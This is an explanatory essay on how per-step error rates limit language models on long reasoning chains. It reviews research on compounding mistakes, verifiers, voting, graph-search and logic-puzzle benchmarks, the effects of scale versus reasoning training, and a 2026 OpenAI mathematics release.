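| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column is ln 0.5 / ln p. To get 100 steps right nine times out of ten, a model needs about 99.9% accuracy per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion about model size from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A gain from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it makes the chains a model can complete ten times longer, so short tests may understate what larger models gain.

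### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues checked whether larger models stay accurate for more steps on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt gives a dictionary pairing common English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion.

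All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. The larger ones then kept the total correct for many more turns, and the gain showed no sign of flattening. Greater knowledge can't explain this, because the prompt supplied everything the models needed. Taking a vote among several answers from the same model didn't reproduce the gain. First-turn accuracy may still have differed slightly between sizes, since 100 trials can't separate 99% accuracy from 99.9%.

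Even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made an error in more than half the trials within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns. To find out why accuracy fell during the task, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors. They then checked whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, even if the previous total was wrong.

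When the history contained no errors, larger models did better, and those above 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, whatever their size. Qwen3 in its thinking mode stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because it worked out each turn from scratch. Greater size therefore solved the problem of long texts, but it took reasoning training to solve the problem of earlier mistakes.

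### Mistakes that a model repairs

Assuming that errors are independent can also make a model seem less reliable than it is, because the model may correct earlier mistakes. If it makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but later corrects nine in ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake. Its chance of completing 100 steps with no uncorrected mistakes rises from 37% to 90%.

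Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, add that most of a text carries little risk. They separate k key tokens, such as logical operators and factual claims, from the remaining n − k, which grammar and context largely determine:

accuracy ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and non-key tokens. In one cited measurement, key tokens make up about 9% of ordinary text. If key tokens are wrong 1% of the time and the others never are, a 1,000-token text is entirely correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

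If key tokens remain a constant 9% of the text, reliability still decays exponentially, though more slowly. It can level off only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that this happens, but they fit no curve to data. The hypothesis seems least likely to hold for a proof, where every new step brings its own logical operators.

### Checking every step

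A separate checker can catch errors more systematically than the model itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analysed a procedure in which a model writes a step, a checker accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the model tries again from the last accepted step. Each step gets at most R attempts. If the checker rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and an accepted step is wrong with probability at most α, the chance of completing N steps correctly is at least

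[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

In their hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts each. The checker rejects half of all attempts, and two in every 10,000 accepted steps are wrong. The formula then guarantees success more than 95% of the time, and the model needs fewer than 200 attempts on average.

More attempts shrink ρᴿ but leave α unchanged. For a 100-step chain to have a 90% chance of being correct, no more than about 0.1% of accepted steps can be wrong, however often the model retries. Checking therefore shifts the 99.9% accuracy requirement from the model to the checker. This helps only where checking a step is easier than producing it, as in formal mathematics.

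Voting can replace a checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

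They gave every move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. Each copy saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system threw away replies that were too long or badly formatted, and collected others until one move led every rival by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

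pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is correct with probability 0.99 and a move needs a lead of three votes to win, voting picks the wrong one about once in a million moves. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate on a single vote was closer to one in a thousand, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

On these moves, small models made mistakes about as rarely as more advanced reasoning models, so a larger one would mainly have cost more. The puzzle suits the method well because the prompt supplied the strategy and every move is easy. A short computer program could solve the whole puzzle. Voting also depends on the copies making different mistakes, and in two runs over the same 10,000 sample moves, no move was wrong both times.

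### Problems that become harder by degrees

In most reasoning problems the model also has to work out which steps to take. *GraphOmni* (Xu, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions about networks of nodes and connections described in text. Some questions involve triangles (three nodes that all connect to each other), breadth-first order (the nodes listed outwards from a starting point) or diameter (the greatest distance between any two nodes). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

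| Question and network size | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion, with reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, 5–10 nodes | 18.56 | 36.57 | 41.36 |
| Triangles, 10–20 nodes | 9.18 | 14.52 | 26.95 |
| Triangles, 20–30 nodes | 4.45 | 4.73 | 19.54 |
| Breadth-first order, 20–30 nodes | 1.38 | 22.03 | 29.53 |
| Diameter, 20–30 nodes | 15.27 | 29.59 | 39.83 |
| Shortest path, 20–30 nodes | 28.31 | 72.53 | 64.28 |

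A tenfold increase in model size doubled the score for counting triangles in the smallest networks but added 0.28 points in the largest, which is within the margin of error. Counting triangles takes a long chain of steps, because a network of 25 nodes contains 2,300 groups of three, and missing one triangle makes the count wrong.

Xu and colleagues conclude that scaling raises the floor of performance while reasoning raises the ceiling, but their figures only partly support this. Size added 44 points on the hard shortest-path questions, where the model has to trace just one good route, and the 72-billion-parameter model beat the reasoning model on them. Qwen3 is also newer than Qwen2.5, so reasoning training isn't the only difference between them. Nor does reasoning training stop accuracy from falling as networks grow. OpenAI's o4-mini counted triangles correctly 84.5% of the time in the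 smallest networks and 17.5% in the largest, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because R1 is V3 with reasoning training added. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested both on finding a path through a network of one-way links. On an older benchmark, V3 found 79% of the paths and R1 found 96%. Those problems were easy by one measure, because their average lookahead was below two. Lookahead is the number of steps a model must search ahead before it can tell which first move is right.

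The researchers then generated problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800. Every model's accuracy fell abruptly to zero, though at larger lookaheads for the reasoning models than for the others. They also rewrote the networks as facts of the form "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal" and asked for the next step of a proof. In that version, the accuracy of R1 and OpenAI's o3 began to collapse between lookaheads of 10 and 64, until it was no better than picking a branch at random. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 found 10% of the network paths when problems had two branches and essentially none when they had more.

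Some researchers had attributed similar earlier collapses to limits on output length. Here the reasoning models rarely reached the limit, and they tended to write less as the problems became harder. Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning for 20 problems in which it wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a link stated in the prompt, then continued consistently down the wrong branch. On unbranched chains, every model was nearly perfect if the prompt listed the links in the order of travel. The researchers conclude that the models reach a limit of reasoning ability, but this explains only part of the failure, because much of it comes from missing one premise among hundreds.

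Rule order also matters when interpreting a more positive result. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open models on chains of if-then rules, and most stayed at or near 100% accuracy even with 128 rules. But the rules in their printed example are in order, and the correct answer is always "True", so a model that answers "True" every time would score 100%.

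When Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain, models without reasoning training scored about zero at every size up to 27 billion parameters, while most models with reasoning training scored between 43% and 73%. The expected answer was "Indeterminate", which the prompt never explained. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so it is hard to call "True" a mistake. The result shows that the larger models kept following the chain, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could have spotted the conflict if asked.

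*Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy on the Omni-MATH problems collapses beyond a critical chain length in seven models, ranging from a 7-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o1-mini. It proposes that every prompt has a built-in limit on how far a model can usefully reason. Meyerson's million-move result is compatible with such a limit, because each copy of the model reasoned about only one move.

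### Whether a larger network can learn to search

Testing a finished model can't show whether it fails because it has too few parameters or because it was trained the wrong way. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers from scratch on an unlimited supply of search problems. Each model had to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal in a graph. The models learned to do this almost perfectly when their training examples ruled out shortcuts.

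The researchers found that every layer of the trained model stores, for each node, a set of other nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance the model can search may double with every layer.

With the model fixed at eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the networks grew. When Saparov and colleagues fixed the networks at 31 nodes and made the model wider, it needed no less training to find the solution. The model still had difficulty with larger networks when it could write out its search. In that setting, bigger models learned from fewer examples but used more computation overall.

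The researchers conclude that adding parameters is unlikely to produce robust search, though they allow that far larger models might differ. However, they varied the width of their models and not the depth, which should help more if the reach of the search doubles with each layer. Yao and colleagues' work on combining facts also pointed to depth.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified Transformer with L layers can tell whether two nodes are connected in networks up to 3ᴸ steps across, or 243 steps with five layers. A deeper model can therefore search further. The model learns the exact method if most of its training examples lie within its limit, but if too many lie beyond it, the model learns a shortcut based on how many connections each node has. Standard Transformers also learned the exact method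 when the researchers kept the training examples within the limit.

### Three kinds of scaling

"Scaling" can mean pre-training a larger model, giving a model more reasoning training, or using more computation for each answer. A reasoning model such as o1 differs from GPT-4o in at least the last two, so comparing the models can't separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of extra computation.

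Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, pull them partly apart with logic grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a row of houses and clues such as "the person who likes milk is Eric", and the model must work out who lives where, what they drink and so on. Six houses with six attributes allow about 10¹⁷ arrangements. These are the percentages of puzzles with every cell right, grouped by the number of possible arrangements:

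| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, majority vote of 128 answers | 84.7 | 32.1 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, any of 128 answers right | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
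| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |

Making Llama 50 times larger helped a great deal on small puzzles but did nothing for the largest. Scoring only whole grids hides some progress, since the share of individual cells that Llama filled correctly across all puzzles rose from 14% to 28% to 46% as the model grew. Lin and colleagues' claim that size can hardly prevent the decline in accuracy is fair for whole solutions. The o1 row slightly overstates that model's performance because the researchers ran it three times and kept the best result.

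Extra computation, such as repeated sampling, can help a model find correct answers without making it larger. GPT-4o solved 32% of the puzzles with one attempt at each, and with 128 attempts it produced at least one correct grid for 69%. A majority vote reached only 38%. Asking the model to look for its own mistakes raised its score by about one point.

The correct answer was often among the attempts, but neither the vote nor the model could identify it. Liu and colleagues found similar potential in repeated attempts by eight reasoning models on pairs of mathematics problems. The share of pairs with at least one fully correct attempt rose from 8% with one attempt to 33% with up to 128.

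Longer reasoning helped more than sampling did. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about 5,300 tokens of hidden reasoning per puzzle, ten times as many as GPT-4o. Its output grew as the puzzles got harder, then levelled off. The effects of reasoning training and longer answers can't be separated here, because the training teaches a model to use the extra length. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. V3 managed at most six when it answered directly, while R1, built on the same base, passed 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176.

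The most prominent test of larger pre-training was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI presented in February 2025 as its largest model for conversation so far. It was built by scaling up pre-training and doesn't reason at length before it answers. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual knowledge, against 38% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI sold as small and cheap. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 37% and GPT-4o 9%, but o3-mini scored 87%.

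The larger model improved on both tests, so pre-training was still producing gains. It improved most clearly in knowledge. On problems with many steps, a much cheaper model with reasoning training did far better than the larger model, as did reasoning models on SLR-Bench's rule-finding puzzles.

The test doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI never published the model's size and changed the training that follows pre-training. It also can't show what GPT-4.5 would have scored after reasoning training.

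### Open mathematics problems in 2026

All of these limits were found in models that are now old, and a collapse on puzzles in 2025 was a poor guide to later results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch, which follows withdrawn research, reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

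A research proof is a long chain of steps, and one false step can invalidate it. As a rough illustration, suppose each manuscript contains 100 steps that must all be right. If each step had a 99% chance of being right, about 450 of the 722 manuscripts would contain a mistake. If the three withdrawn papers were the only faulty ones, about one step in 24,000 would be wrong in the final texts. No model in the tests above has an error rate near that low in a single pass, except on very simple steps.

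The published papers are a selection, however. OpenAI reported progress on about 9% of the problems, so failure was still the usual outcome for a new problem picked from the same list. The 9% measures how often the model makes progress, whereas the three withdrawals reflect how often published results are sound.

When a proof is written as computer-checkable code, a checker such as Lean tests every inference against fixed rules, which brings Liu and colleagues' α close to zero for the steps it covers. A long proof that passes is as reliable as a short one, provided that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Such checking catches small local slips like the sign error that undermined three OpenAI papers at once.

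These results cannot be credited to size alone. The model almost certainly combines larger pre-training, far more reasoning training and much more computation per problem than the models of 2025, and OpenAI has released no smaller model trained in the same way for comparison. Some of the reliability also comes from the proof checker rather than the model. The results do refute the idea that accumulating errors prevent language models from reasoning through long chains of steps.

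### What size still contributes

Reasoning training starts from a pre-trained model, and a better pre-trained model may lead to better reasoning. OpenAI argued this when it released GPT-4.5, describing models of its kind as a stronger foundation for reasoning. Lin and Huang's comparison of reasoning-trained models supports the argument, since the larger ones solved six or seven percentage points more of the hard problems. Under the pⁿ formula, such an advantage would grow on longer tasks. A model that is right on 99.5% of steps completes 61% of 100-step chains, while one that is right on 99% completes 37%.

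Sceptics reply that there are cheaper ways to get the same improvement than making models larger. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters counted triangles four times as accurately as a Qwen2.5 model nine times its size. Reasoning training removed the tendency to repeat earlier errors, which increasing model size to 200 billion parameters had not done. GPT-4.1-mini made a million correct moves with the help of voting.

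How far that reply holds depends on how accurate the model is on each step. Voting favours whichever answer is most common. If a model finds the right step 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right step only 23% of the time, and requiring a longer lead makes this worse. With a reliable checker, even a model that is right once in a hundred attempts will find the right step if it can make enough attempts. But where no such checker exists, as in most arguments in ordinary language, the model has to be right more often than not before any of these methods can help. A larger model may be that accurate on steps where a smaller one isn't, and so may a better-trained model of the same size.
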